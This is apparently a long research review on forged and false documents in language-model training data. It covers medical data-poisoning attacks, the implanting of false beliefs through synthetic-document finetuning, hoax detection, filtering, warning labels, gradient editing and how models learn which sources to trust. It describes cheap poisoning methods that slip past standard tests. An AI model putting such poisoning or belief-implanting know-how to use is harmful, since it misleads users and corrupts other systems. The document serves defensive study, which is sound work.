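A study by Alber and colleagues in Nature Medicine comes closer to the problem of forged documents, because it used false articles and no trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ, describes how the researchers planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. In one attack, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 2,000 articles for about five dollars and used them to replace one million of 100 billion training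 tokens, or 0.001%. Harmful content in the model's output then rose by 4.8%.

That is a modest rise in how often a model gives harmful answers, which is different from how firmly it holds a particular claim. But standard medical tests didn't detect the altered models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work. Checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

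Tian and Rizoiu found a larger effect with falsehoods that had circulated on social media. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 passages based on the posts, models said the arson arrests had happened in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so searching for that number would have missed most of the false answers. But the passages made up 1.76% of a short course of extra training, a far higher share than they would in pretraining.

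The number of documents needed to make a difference therefore seems to depend on how much competing text a claim has. None of these experiments tested a false claim about an invented name such as "bixonimania", which would have almost no competing text.

### How filters choose what to delete

No developer can read a corpus of trillions of tokens, so filters rely on signals that take little compute to check. Bergmanis and colleagues first used lists of banned web domains, including those of the Pravda network. They then deduplicated the text, marking a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word runs had already appeared. They also used simple rules to remove text that didn't look like normal prose, such as documents with fewer than 50 words or too many digits.

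Many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles examples of good writing. The examples might come from encyclopedias, textbooks or pages that another model has rated highly.

A good forgery can pass all of these filters. The bixonimania preprints were on Preprints.org, which also hosts thousands of genuine papers, so a list of banned domains would have kept them. They were long enough and written in ordinary scientific prose, with an abstract and references. A quality classifier gives high scores to text with these features, and forgers imitate them. Deduplication removes copies of a forged text but keeps retellings in different words, and varied retellings implant a belief more deeply than close paraphrases do.

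Stricter filters also remove more genuine text. After applying the domain lists, Bergmanis and colleagues still found propaganda in their Russian text, so they sorted the text into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, which must have included accurate writing on the same subjects, including articles that exposed the propaganda.

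Banning whole domains does even more harm in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million articles from state media, estimates that state media supply up to 17.8% of all web text in Uyghur. A developer who deleted all the state media text would lose a large part of the material a model could use to learn the language.

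### Detecting a hoax from its text

A more selective filter would have to recognise a hoax from its text. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *HOAXPEDIA*, tested how well software can do this. They matched 311 articles that Wikipedia's editors had identified as hoaxes with about 30,000 genuine articles whose titles were similar in meaning, so that a classifier couldn't rely on topic alone.

By simple measures, the hoaxes were almost indistinguishable from the genuine articles. The median sentence had 22 words in the hoaxes and 21 in the genuine articles, and a standard formula put both at about the same reading level. But some language models could learn subtler differences. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged articles that really are hoaxes, with recall, the share of hoaxes that the classifier flags:

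F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the scores of RoBERTa-large, the best text classifier tested, and of a simpler classifier that used only the dates of each article's edits. A perfect classifier would score 1.

| Genuine articles per hoax | Full text | First sentence only | Text without first sentence | Edit dates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
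| 10 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke say that removing the first sentence lowers the score by only about 2%, but this is true only in the easiest setting. With 100 genuine articles per hoax, removing it lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.58. Without that sentence, the classifier had a precision of 67% and a recall of 51% at this ratio. It wrongly flagged fewer than one genuine article in 300, but it missed almost half of the hoaxes.

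If only one document in 10,000 were a hoax, the same error rates would mean deleting about fifty genuine documents for every hoax caught. A developer could probably accept this loss, since it would be less than 0.3% of the genuine text. The missed hoaxes are the greater problem, and they are presumably the best-made ones.

The edit dates did slightly better than the text, although the researchers could recover them for only 164 of the hoaxes. Hoaxes tended to get a burst of edits when they first appeared and another when editors discussed deleting them, with little in between. The second burst appears only once someone suspects the hoax, so it can't help a filter catch an article that nobody has questioned. A text-only training corpus also usually lacks edit history.

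The classifiers date from 2024 or earlier. Current models would probably do better because they can check an article against more facts, but they would also cost far more to run on a whole corpus.

### What filtering can remove

Filtering works well when the unwanted text has a distinctive vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They filtered in two stages to save computing power. A program first searched every pretraining document for terms from a list, and about 92% contained too few to need further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to delete, using less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

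Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered text. When the models had to judge possible answers without seeing them side by side, they did no better than chance on the dangerous subjects. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models remained largely ignorant of the dangerous subjects after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out.

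Forgeries are harder to select in this way. A forged memo dated 1954 uses the same words as genuine memos from that year. Developers could filter out documents that contain "MJ-12" or "bixonimania", but they would have to know the names first, and they would also remove every article that exposes the fakes.

### What a filtered model doesn't know

The main objection to removal is that a model trained without both the forgeries and the articles about them can't tell a user what the forgeries are. If a user pastes in the Majestic 12 briefing for Eisenhower, the model might flag the odd date format, but it will lack the information about what the National Archives found in its records. The same problem arises when a web search returns the forgery.

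O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem. Their filtered models could answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool can undo a filter on dangerous knowledge. Similarly, a model trained without forgeries could take its whole account of a subject from a forged page, with nothing in its training to contradict it.

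Some researchers have also argued that models need bad examples to learn to resist them. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that this result applies to general tendencies, such as rudeness, and that filtering still works for precise facts found in few documents. The claims in a single forgery belong to the second group, but recognising forgeries in general is more like a skill, and a model may need many examples of fakes and their exposure to learn it. If so, deleting all forgeries could make a model easier to fool, though deleting one would do little harm.

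Defenders of removal can reply that developers should delete the forgery and keep the debunkings. Klass's article and the National Archives' page describe the Majestic 12 papers in enough detail for a model to learn their contents and why they are fake. The papers' claims would then appear in the training data mostly alongside the reasons to reject them.

The best version of the proposal removes forgeries and believers' retellings of them but keeps the documents that debunk them. Researchers don't seem to have tested it by training one model on a forgery and its debunkings and another on the debunkings alone. It also requires a classifier that can tell a debunking from a believer's retelling, which is difficult because both use the same names and dates and quote the same passages, and believers often mention official denials to dismiss them. Because a debunking repeats the false claim, a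 model might also learn the claim but not the refutation. The same risk applies to keeping the forgery and attaching a label to it.

Developers also have to recognize a forgery before they can remove it. The bixonimania preprints were online for about two years with little or no published debunking for developers to keep in the training data. A developer who collected text in 2025 would have had no reason to delete the preprints or the Cureus article that cited one of them.

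Removal is therefore most useful against sources that produce false documents in bulk. Developers can exclude tens of thousands of Pravda pages by blocking a short list of domains, and reporting about the network remains available on other sites. They can remove an individual forgery only after someone has exposed it. By then they usually know what is wrong with the document, so they could instead keep it and attach that explanation.

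## The view that forged documents should stay in, marked as false

Research libraries keep forgeries and identify them as forgeries in the catalogue. Many hold copies of the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, which purport to be the minutes of secret meetings where Jewish leaders planned to dominate the world. A Russian newspaper first printed the Protocols in 1903. In August 1921 Philip Graves, a correspondent of The Times of London, showed that the forger had copied many passages from an 1864 French satire of Napoleon III by the lawyer Maurice Joly, which has nothing to do with Jews.

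Graves made his case by printing passages from the two books side by side. A model can explain this proof properly only if it has learned the contents of the Protocols. It also needs the text in order to recognise a passage that a user pastes in without a title, or that someone has reworded for a new conspiracy theory. Training on debunkings alone would teach it little beyond the passages they quote.

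Some researchers would deliberately add false claims to the training data. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes that 5–10% of finetuning tokens should be fact-checked false claims, each explicitly labelled as false and accompanied by the correct information. The model would then practise rejecting falsehoods, but this works only if it learns the label together with the claim.

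Developers can mark a document in several places. A tag before the text can give metadata, such as its web address, without judging the contents. A warning before or after the text can state that the document is false. A correction can also appear inside the text, beside the claim it corrects.

### What source tags have shown

Most developers remove information about a document's source before pretraining. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a study of how models judge information in context, argues that models therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. It suggests training with source information as a possible remedy.

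Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They trained the model to predict only the text, not the domain. For the last 10% of training they left the domains out so the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

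The tags seem to help by showing which documents belong together. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain with a random string, the average score was the same, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned which sites are reliable. An experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) suggests that the model may also learn from the documents themselves which groups are worth more attention.

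One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. The model with tags scored 38.5 on it and the ordinary model 35.2. But the ordinary model reached 37.8 with more data, and the researchers trained each model only once, so this is weak evidence that tags make a model more truthful.

Tags changed how the model wrote. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's domain made toxic text several times less likely. A trivia site's domain raised the score on a common-sense test from 54.7 to 60.9, while the domain of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. An invented domain, factquizmaster.com, also improved the answers. A model can evidently learn to imitate a certain kind of site, but these results don't show what it will assert when the prompt has no tag.

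A tag that says only "forged" or "authentic" may be too crude to help a model learn faster. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up pretraining, while scores for educational quality and labels for topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained tags sped it up. Both papers measured how fast a model learns, so they leave open whether a crude tag could still affect what it believes.

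In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer to testing how a model chooses between competing claims. They trained models on news articles, each preceded by its web address, country and continent. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes census figures, changing the country named in the prompt. A 3-billion-parameter model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, compared with 21.4% for a model trained without the tags. Both answers were true somewhere, so the test was about where a claim applies, not whether it is true. A model faces a similar choice between a forger's claim and a historian's correction, but a user who asks about the Protocols doesn't supply a tag to guide that choice.

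For the mark to work, the model has to connect it with each claim in the document. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, 2024) tested this with 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with its own identifier. They trained a small model on all the documents, used half of them to teach it to cite identifiers, and tested it on the other half.

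Placing one identifier at the start or end of a document mostly failed to teach the model to name its sources. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that the model linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to its separate facts. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. Repetition added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method took less computation. It put the identifier once at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before naming its source. These results suggest that a model might not connect a single label at the top of a forgery to most of the claims below it.

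Large-scale tagging is practical. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large model, describes placing tags for type, language, domain and source before each text in pretraining. A developer with such a system could add a tag for authenticity with little extra work.

A model may still ignore the label when it reads a marked document in its context. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found that the models never used provenance labels on their own and used them only 3% of the time when prompted to. It attributes this to training, where models see countless source names but never have to predict how reliable a source is.

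### Warnings that the model can read but doesn't learn from

An explicit warning should be easier to use than a source name, because it directly labels the document as false. Slocum and colleagues tested such warnings in experiments with synthetic document finetuning. They began every document with a sentence saying that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. In a second version, they also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts.

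When shown these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, a model easily found the warning and recognised that the contents were false. But when a model was trained on the same documents, both warnings weakened its belief only in egregious claims, such as a false law of gravity. A more conspicuous warning, that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

Background knowledge didn't protect the model either. The researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining how synthetic documents implant false beliefs, but it still believed the implanted claims as readily as before.

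A model trained on documents that come with a denial learns the claim but not the denial. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, calls this effect Negation Neglect, a name from earlier research. Penman reports that it extends to conduct, with models trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopting the misbehaviour almost as often as models trained on unlabelled examples.

The training penalty helps to explain why a model can learn a false claim from documents that warn against it. The model can lower the penalty on these documents by making the claim more likely everywhere or only after a warning, and both work equally well. Only other knowledge or text about the subject favours the narrower change, and there is little of either for an invented disease. There is much more for the law of gravity, which may be why warnings helped with the egregious claims. Penman offers another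 possible reason that warnings can fail, which is that a warning has far fewer tokens than the document after it.

The wording of the mark may also matter. Gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, reported that a flat statement that a document was false had little effect on finetuned models' belief in it. Belief fell significantly when the note attributed the document to a known fiction writer or included a credible expert's denial. The experiments were informal and the account is brief, but the result is plausible because ordinary text contains many expert denials and few bare statements that the next page is false. If the result is confirmed, a note explaining how Graves exposed the Protocols would be a better mark than the word "forgery".

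### Training the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that prevented belief. They turned the false claims into conversations between a user and an assistant, and put before each one an instruction that gave the false story, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the instruction after training and questioned the model normally, it didn't believe the claims, even the plausible ones.

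Neither the conversations nor the instruction to pretend was enough alone. Training on similar conversations with only a warning still implanted the plausible claims. When the researchers put the instruction at the top of ordinary documents, it prevented belief in the egregious claims. It weakened belief in the others on some tests but didn't remove it.

Their explanation is that a model already has ways of playing a role, and that an instruction to pretend makes training change those instead of whatever produces its normal answers. On this account, a warning fails because it tells the model about the text without changing the role the model plays while learning to produce it.

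The result may have a simpler explanation. The instruction contained the false story, so the model could predict the assistant's replies by copying from it, without storing as much of the story in its weights. The longer warning also summarised the story and didn't prevent belief, which counts against this explanation, but that test used documents rather than conversations.

The difference matters for forgeries, because a model that never stored the story couldn't explain it. The researchers measured whether the model treated the claims as true, but didn't report whether it could still describe them. A developer who turned the Protocols into role-play might produce a model that doesn't treat their claims as true but also can't describe them.

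### Editing the gradient

Penman left the documents unmarked and changed what the model learned from them. After a model processes some text, the training software calculates a gradient, which specifies how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty. Penman built a module, called Goggles, that adds a correction to the gradient before the weights change:

weight change = update(g + r)

Here g is the ordinary gradient from the document and r is the module's correction. The model would learn from g alone that the claim is true, but with r added it should learn that the claim exists and is fictional.

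To teach the module what correction to make, Penman used Qwen3-8B as its own teacher. The model answered questions about roughly 4,000 invented subjects and four larger sets of documents, with a prompt saying that certain material was fictional. Penman then repeatedly trained fresh copies on the documents through the module, without that prompt. After each stretch of training, the software adjusted the module to bring the copy's answers closer to the teacher's. Unrelated questions kept the rest of the model's behaviour from changing.

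After this preparation the module stays fixed, and a developer can use it on documents about new subjects. It is used only during training, and the finished model runs without it.

One test used about 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another used a similar set about an invented dentist in Portland. Two shorter tests covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented subjects from different fields. An answer counted as resisting the claim only if it was coherent and treated the content as false. An answer that made up opening hours for the dentist counted as belief.

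| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents with warnings before and after | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Module, "fictional" version | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Module, "planted by Redwood Research" version | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Copying a teacher's answers | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

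Models trained on the documents with warnings resisted the claims about 9% of the time on average, no better than models trained without warnings. Penman reports roughly 91% for the module. The "fictional" version averages 88% across the four tests and the other version 95%, so the 91% figure appears to combine them.

The second version of the module, which is closer to what a library catalogue does, taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as a test. The trained model mentioned this origin in 79% of answers resisting the dentist story, in 10% of those resisting the Sheeran story, and never in answers to neutral questions. It seems to have learned the documents' origin as a fact it could mention when relevant.

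The module had little effect on general ability, with scores on TruthfulQA and a test of graduate-level science staying within the margin of error. The Redwood version slightly worsened the model's handling of real facts connected with the invented subjects, with a measured drift of 0.033 compared with 0.003 after ordinary finetuning. This side effect could be larger for forgeries, which often surround a false claim with true ones. A model that learned to treat the Majestic 12 papers as fiction shouldn't start to doubt that Project Grudge existed.

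### Costs and limits of the test

Preparing one module took about 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 190 GPU-hours, and a developer would have to repeat this for each new kind of message and each new model. That is little compute next to pretraining. But Penman tested only one model, with 8 billion weights, and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. The test doesn't show whether the method works when a large model learns from trillions of tokens.

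The results also depend on the training settings. According to Penman, the module has no effect if the model learns in smaller steps than those used to prepare it. Yet the Sheeran and dentist tests succeeded with steps a tenth of that size, over much longer training, so the limit is unclear. The margins of error come from reshuffling the documents for a single finished module, and a second module prepared the same way might do better or worse.

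In-context distillation, a simpler method, did about as well on the two subjects where Penman tried it. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on a teacher's answers to questions about them. Only the teacher gets a note that the documents are fictional. The method needs new questions and answers for every subject, and Penman estimated that the 74 shorter subjects would require about 1,000 more questions.

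For a famous forgery such as the Protocols, developers could, with little effort, write a few hundred questions, have a model answer them with the forgery's history in its prompt, and train on both the text and the answers. Training on the answers directly penalises the model for repeating the forgery's claims when no warning is present, which a warning does not do. The module would be more useful for thousands of obscure forgeries, because writing questions for each would take too long.

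### What a marking scheme would need

Someone first has to decide which documents are forged. Librarians can rely on long-settled scholarship for The Protocols of the Elders of Zion, but scholars still dispute the authorship of many old texts, and a label with only two values can't express that uncertainty. Marking forgeries as false also confuses authenticity with truth, since a forged charter may describe a real grant of land. A useful mark would record the claimed origin, the likely true origin, who established it and how certain they are, and would keep this separate from any judgment about whether the contents are true.

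The decision also has to cover retellings. As with removal, someone would have to find the books, articles and forum posts that repeat a forgery's story and tell them apart from debunkings.

A mistaken mark does more harm when marks are more effective. If a developer puts a mistaken warning on a genuine leak, the experiments suggest that the model will mostly ignore it. If the developer passes the same leak through a module like Penman's, the model will probably learn that a real document is fictional, and may say so confidently to a journalist who asks. Governments and companies would then have a reason to press for such marks on documents that embarrass them.

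This approach also requires a signal that training doesn't discard. Warnings at the top and bottom of a document don't meet this requirement when the claims are plausible, as a competent forger's are. Corrections beside each claim might work better, since repeating an identifier after every sentence helped a model connect it with individual facts, but the warnings tested by Slocum and colleagues and by Penman were outside the text. Training on correct answers and editing the gradient both worked in small experiments, but like removal, neither can help with a forgery that nobody has exposed.

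## The view that models can learn which sources to trust

A model that had learned how reliable different kinds of source are could discount a forgery before anyone identified it, whereas removal and marking can only happen afterwards. For example, it could give little weight to preprints by unknown doctors at an unknown university, such as the bixonimania papers, even if no one had yet questioned the disease.

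### The evidence inside a corpus

The argument for this view is that a corpus contains evidence about which of its sources are reliable. A model can compare many of a source's statements with what it has learned from other sources. The sums in a good textbook follow rules that hold throughout the corpus, and the dates in a good encyclopedia match those in biographies and obituaries. A source that agrees with the others where the model can compare them is probably more reliable in its other statements too.

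Agreement between sources is evidence because there are usually many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Suppose that two sources each give the right answer with probability r, that their errors fall evenly on k wrong answers, and that no answer is likelier than another beforehand. If the sources work independently and agree, then

P(right | they agree) = r² / [r² + (1 − r)²/k]

Suppose two independent sources are each right 60% of the time (r = 0.6) and, when wrong, each gives one of 10 equally likely wrong answers (k = 10). If they agree, the chance that their answer is right rises from 60% to about 96%. If one source copied the other, the chance stays at 60%. Agreement is much easier to detect in a training corpus than copying.

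The training penalty gives a model a reason to use this evidence. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much a model gains in an idealised corpus, where a share ρ of the texts state only true facts and the rest state random ones. If the model can tell from a text's first statement which kind of text it is reading, its average penalty on the next statement falls by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

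The gain is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small models still learned the distinction when one text in a thousand was false, though they took longer. When every text was true, the models the researchers trained in full didn't learn it. A developer who removed every falsehood from a corpus might therefore also remove the contrast from which a model learns to recognise unreliable text.

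### Two invented news outlets

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether a model can learn a source's reliability from its training text. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did. One outlet might report that a chatbot answered in German, and the other that it did something else.

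For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, each matching one outlet's report. The researchers defined TechNews's reliability as the share of these descriptions that matched its reports, and the rest matched BusinessNews. They finetuned GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on all this text. They then asked it about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

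| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

These figures are averages over five training runs. The model clearly favoured the more reliable outlet, and at 75% reliability it followed TechNews more often than TechNews had been right. That makes sense because a model that has to give one answer makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more reliable source. But a user who saw only the answer wouldn't know that the source was wrong a quarter of the time.

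The model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave like the chatbot the more reliable outlet had described, their early results were inconclusive. The task was also unusually clear, with two outlets, one subject and the source named before every report.

### Tags that change later learning

The GPT-3 model may have learned both reports equally well and chosen between them only when it answered. A stronger possibility is that a source's record changes how much a model learns from that source's later statements. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) tested this. Implicit meta-learning is the paper's term for a model learning, as a by-product of ordinary training, which texts are worth learning from.

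They gave famous people random aliases and wrote short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. The tags were random strings, so the model couldn't know anything about them from pretraining. The experiment used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion weights, and facts about 4,000 people. Training had two stages:

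1. The model learned from definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted the person it named, so if "xyz" was Cleopatra, "xyz" had been a queen. When a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers were false of the person it named.
2. The model learned from definitions of new aliases, without any questions. All of these definitions were correct, and the tags were the only sign of which ones to trust.

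When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the ones tagged reliable more when answering other questions.

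In further runs, the researchers varied how often the tags were right. When the tags were right half the time, they had no influence, and the model relied on whether a definition fitted the questions and answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they mattered more than the fit, and the model adopted false definitions with the reliable tag more readily than true definitions with the unreliable one. A forger who can pass as a source with a good record could therefore benefit from that record even when other texts contradict the forgery.

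Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the first stage changes the direction of later learning. Before the second stage, they compared the gradient for each new definition with the gradients for questions about the same person. The two were more alike when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning that definition should also improve the model's answers about that person. The researchers don't consider this a complete explanation.

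On direct questions about names, however, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that a bad record hurts a source than that a good record helps it. A forger who invents a new name, as the makers of bixonimania did, would benefit from this because a new name has no bad record.

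The effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, a detail that varies widely in real text, and only in models with at least about a billion weights.

### Truthful personas

Web pages rarely have a tag showing their record of accuracy, and most authors write about only a few subjects. A model that meets an unfamiliar author would have to judge that author by how much they resemble others. Joshi and colleagues propose this idea and call a group of similar, usually truthful authors a truthful persona.

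Joshi and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with a small model trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation named its author and used one of four invented operators. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Three authors used all four operators and four others used only three, so the researchers could test which meaning the model predicted when those four authors used the remaining operator.

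In one version of the data, two of the three complete authors were truthful about every operator and the third was untruthful about every operator. The model predicted that a truthful author would use the true meaning of the unseen operator and an untruthful author would use the false one. In the other version, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, and the model's predictions became erratic. It predicted falsehood even from the most truthful of the other authors, whose closest match among the complete authors had used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

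Models extended trust to a new subject only when authors in the training data were reliable or unreliable across subjects. Real sources are less uniform. A newspaper may report elections accurately and medical research badly, and a forged archive may contain many correct dates.

Joshi and colleagues also finetuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on correct answers to questions that people often get wrong. On unrelated questions from the same test, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to the researchers' own ratings. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it.

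These results suggest that the model already had some general way of giving truthful or untruthful answers, but the evidence is mixed. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Many questions in the main test also contain a false assumption, so a model can improve by learning to say "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features truthful authors share may be superficial.

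### What later work confirms and limits

These experiments used models far weaker than today's. Research since 2025 supports the idea that models learn something about sources, but it also shows that agreement within a corpus can mislead them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the experiments with outlets and tags as inference, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because this explains why other training texts confirm the source's statements.

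Ravfogel and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, to complete a fact about which language someone speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. A model can evidently use earlier errors to predict what will follow.

It is less clear how strongly falsehoods cluster in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in 2,913 news articles with labeled events, two events labeled "false" appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labeled false, so the result is weak evidence about dishonest or mistaken articles.

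*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models trained on images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and that these associations affect the models' judgments. These associations correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, but the comparison covers only eight outlets, mainly in English, and the ratings are disputed. The paper also warns that someone could use a trusted brand to make doubtful content look credible.

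A model may know a source's reputation and still use that knowledge badly. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 13 models, found that a source's popularity changed answers more than its reliability did, though both effects were small. A model may fail such a test because it misjudges the source or because it ignores its own correct judgment. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits that benchmark with separating the two failures. Models also respond unevenly when the prompt gives an explicit figure for a source's reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models, and *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved towards advice from a source described as never right.

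Krestnikov's experiments with correct and false mathematics show the strongest limit on learning from agreement. In the runs described earlier, correct answers had a modest advantage over random errors but usually none over errors that followed one consistent rule. Krestnikov found the same contrast in models with up to about 3 billion weights.

The number of false texts mattered much more when they agreed. With four different random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-weight model assigned 36% of the probability to the correct answer, rather than the 20% expected from frequency alone. When the false solutions all followed the same rule, models usually followed the majority. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

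Krestnikov also changed names consistently throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals.

### A preference for formal writing

A model that learns which texts agree with the rest of its corpus may come to rely on how those texts look. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people. They wrote two conflicting biographies of each person, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. They presented one biography in five texts of one style and the other in five texts of another. After finetuning Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

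| Styles in conflict | Facts on which the model preferred the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model favoured formal and correctly spelled texts, but how strongly depended on the type of fact. It preferred newspapers to novels for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference remained when the researchers worded the test statements like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching the style of the statements.

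Other models behaved similarly, including two trained mainly for Chinese. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size. Llama 2 also learned formal texts faster when there was no conflicting version.

Li and colleagues then investigated where such preferences come from. They began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added neutral texts and varied how often these supported each group's version. They tested the model on other people, for whom it had seen only the conflicting newspaper reports. When both groups had equal support, the model had almost no preference. As support for one group increased, the model favoured that group's reports about the test people as well.

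The model even learned a rule about issue numbers. All the reports in this test came from the same invented newspaper, but issues numbered below 1,000 agreed with the neutral texts more often than later issues. The model came to prefer the earlier issues, so its judgment of a source didn't depend on recognising a particular name.

Existing preferences could also change. A model's preference for newspaper-style over novel-style biographies disappeared when Li and colleagues supplied neutral texts that supported both equally, and it reversed when those texts supported the novel-style ones nine to one. This suggests that the model had favoured formal writing because such writing usually agreed with the rest of the pretraining data, although the researchers did not test pretraining itself.

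### Documents with and without authorities

Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found that models can learn to trust a source, so Slocum and colleagues had reason to expect that documents citing respected authorities would implant a false belief more deeply. To test this, they had a language model rewrite their synthetic documents. One version replaced invented people and institutions with well-known ones, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. The rewrites changed as little else as possible.

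All three versions implanted the false claims about equally well. But when Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language with everyday language, belief fell slightly on some tests, especially one that showed the model detailed technical accounts of the true and false versions. Because this rewriting also made many documents more generic, the result doesn't show that technical wording itself made the original documents more convincing.

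### When a cue carries weight

These results fit together if a sign of reliability affects a model only after it has helped the model predict something. Random tags and invented newspapers began without any meaning. They gained influence when one tag or newspaper agreed with other training texts more often than its rival, and had little or none when both agreed equally often. One way to express how much a cue should count is

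weight of a cue = log [P(cue | reliable text) / P(cue | unreliable text)]

The weight is zero if the cue is equally common in both kinds of text, however impressive it looks to a human reader.

In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, all the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so finetuning on them could not teach the model to trust a document citing Stanford more than one citing an invented institute. Any difference in trust had to come from pretraining, where a mention of Stanford is probably a weak cue. Careful articles mention the university, but so do rumours, advertisements and hoaxes, because anyone can type its name. A page on Stanford's own website is better evidence of the university's involvement, but the rewritten documents didn't include that kind of cue.

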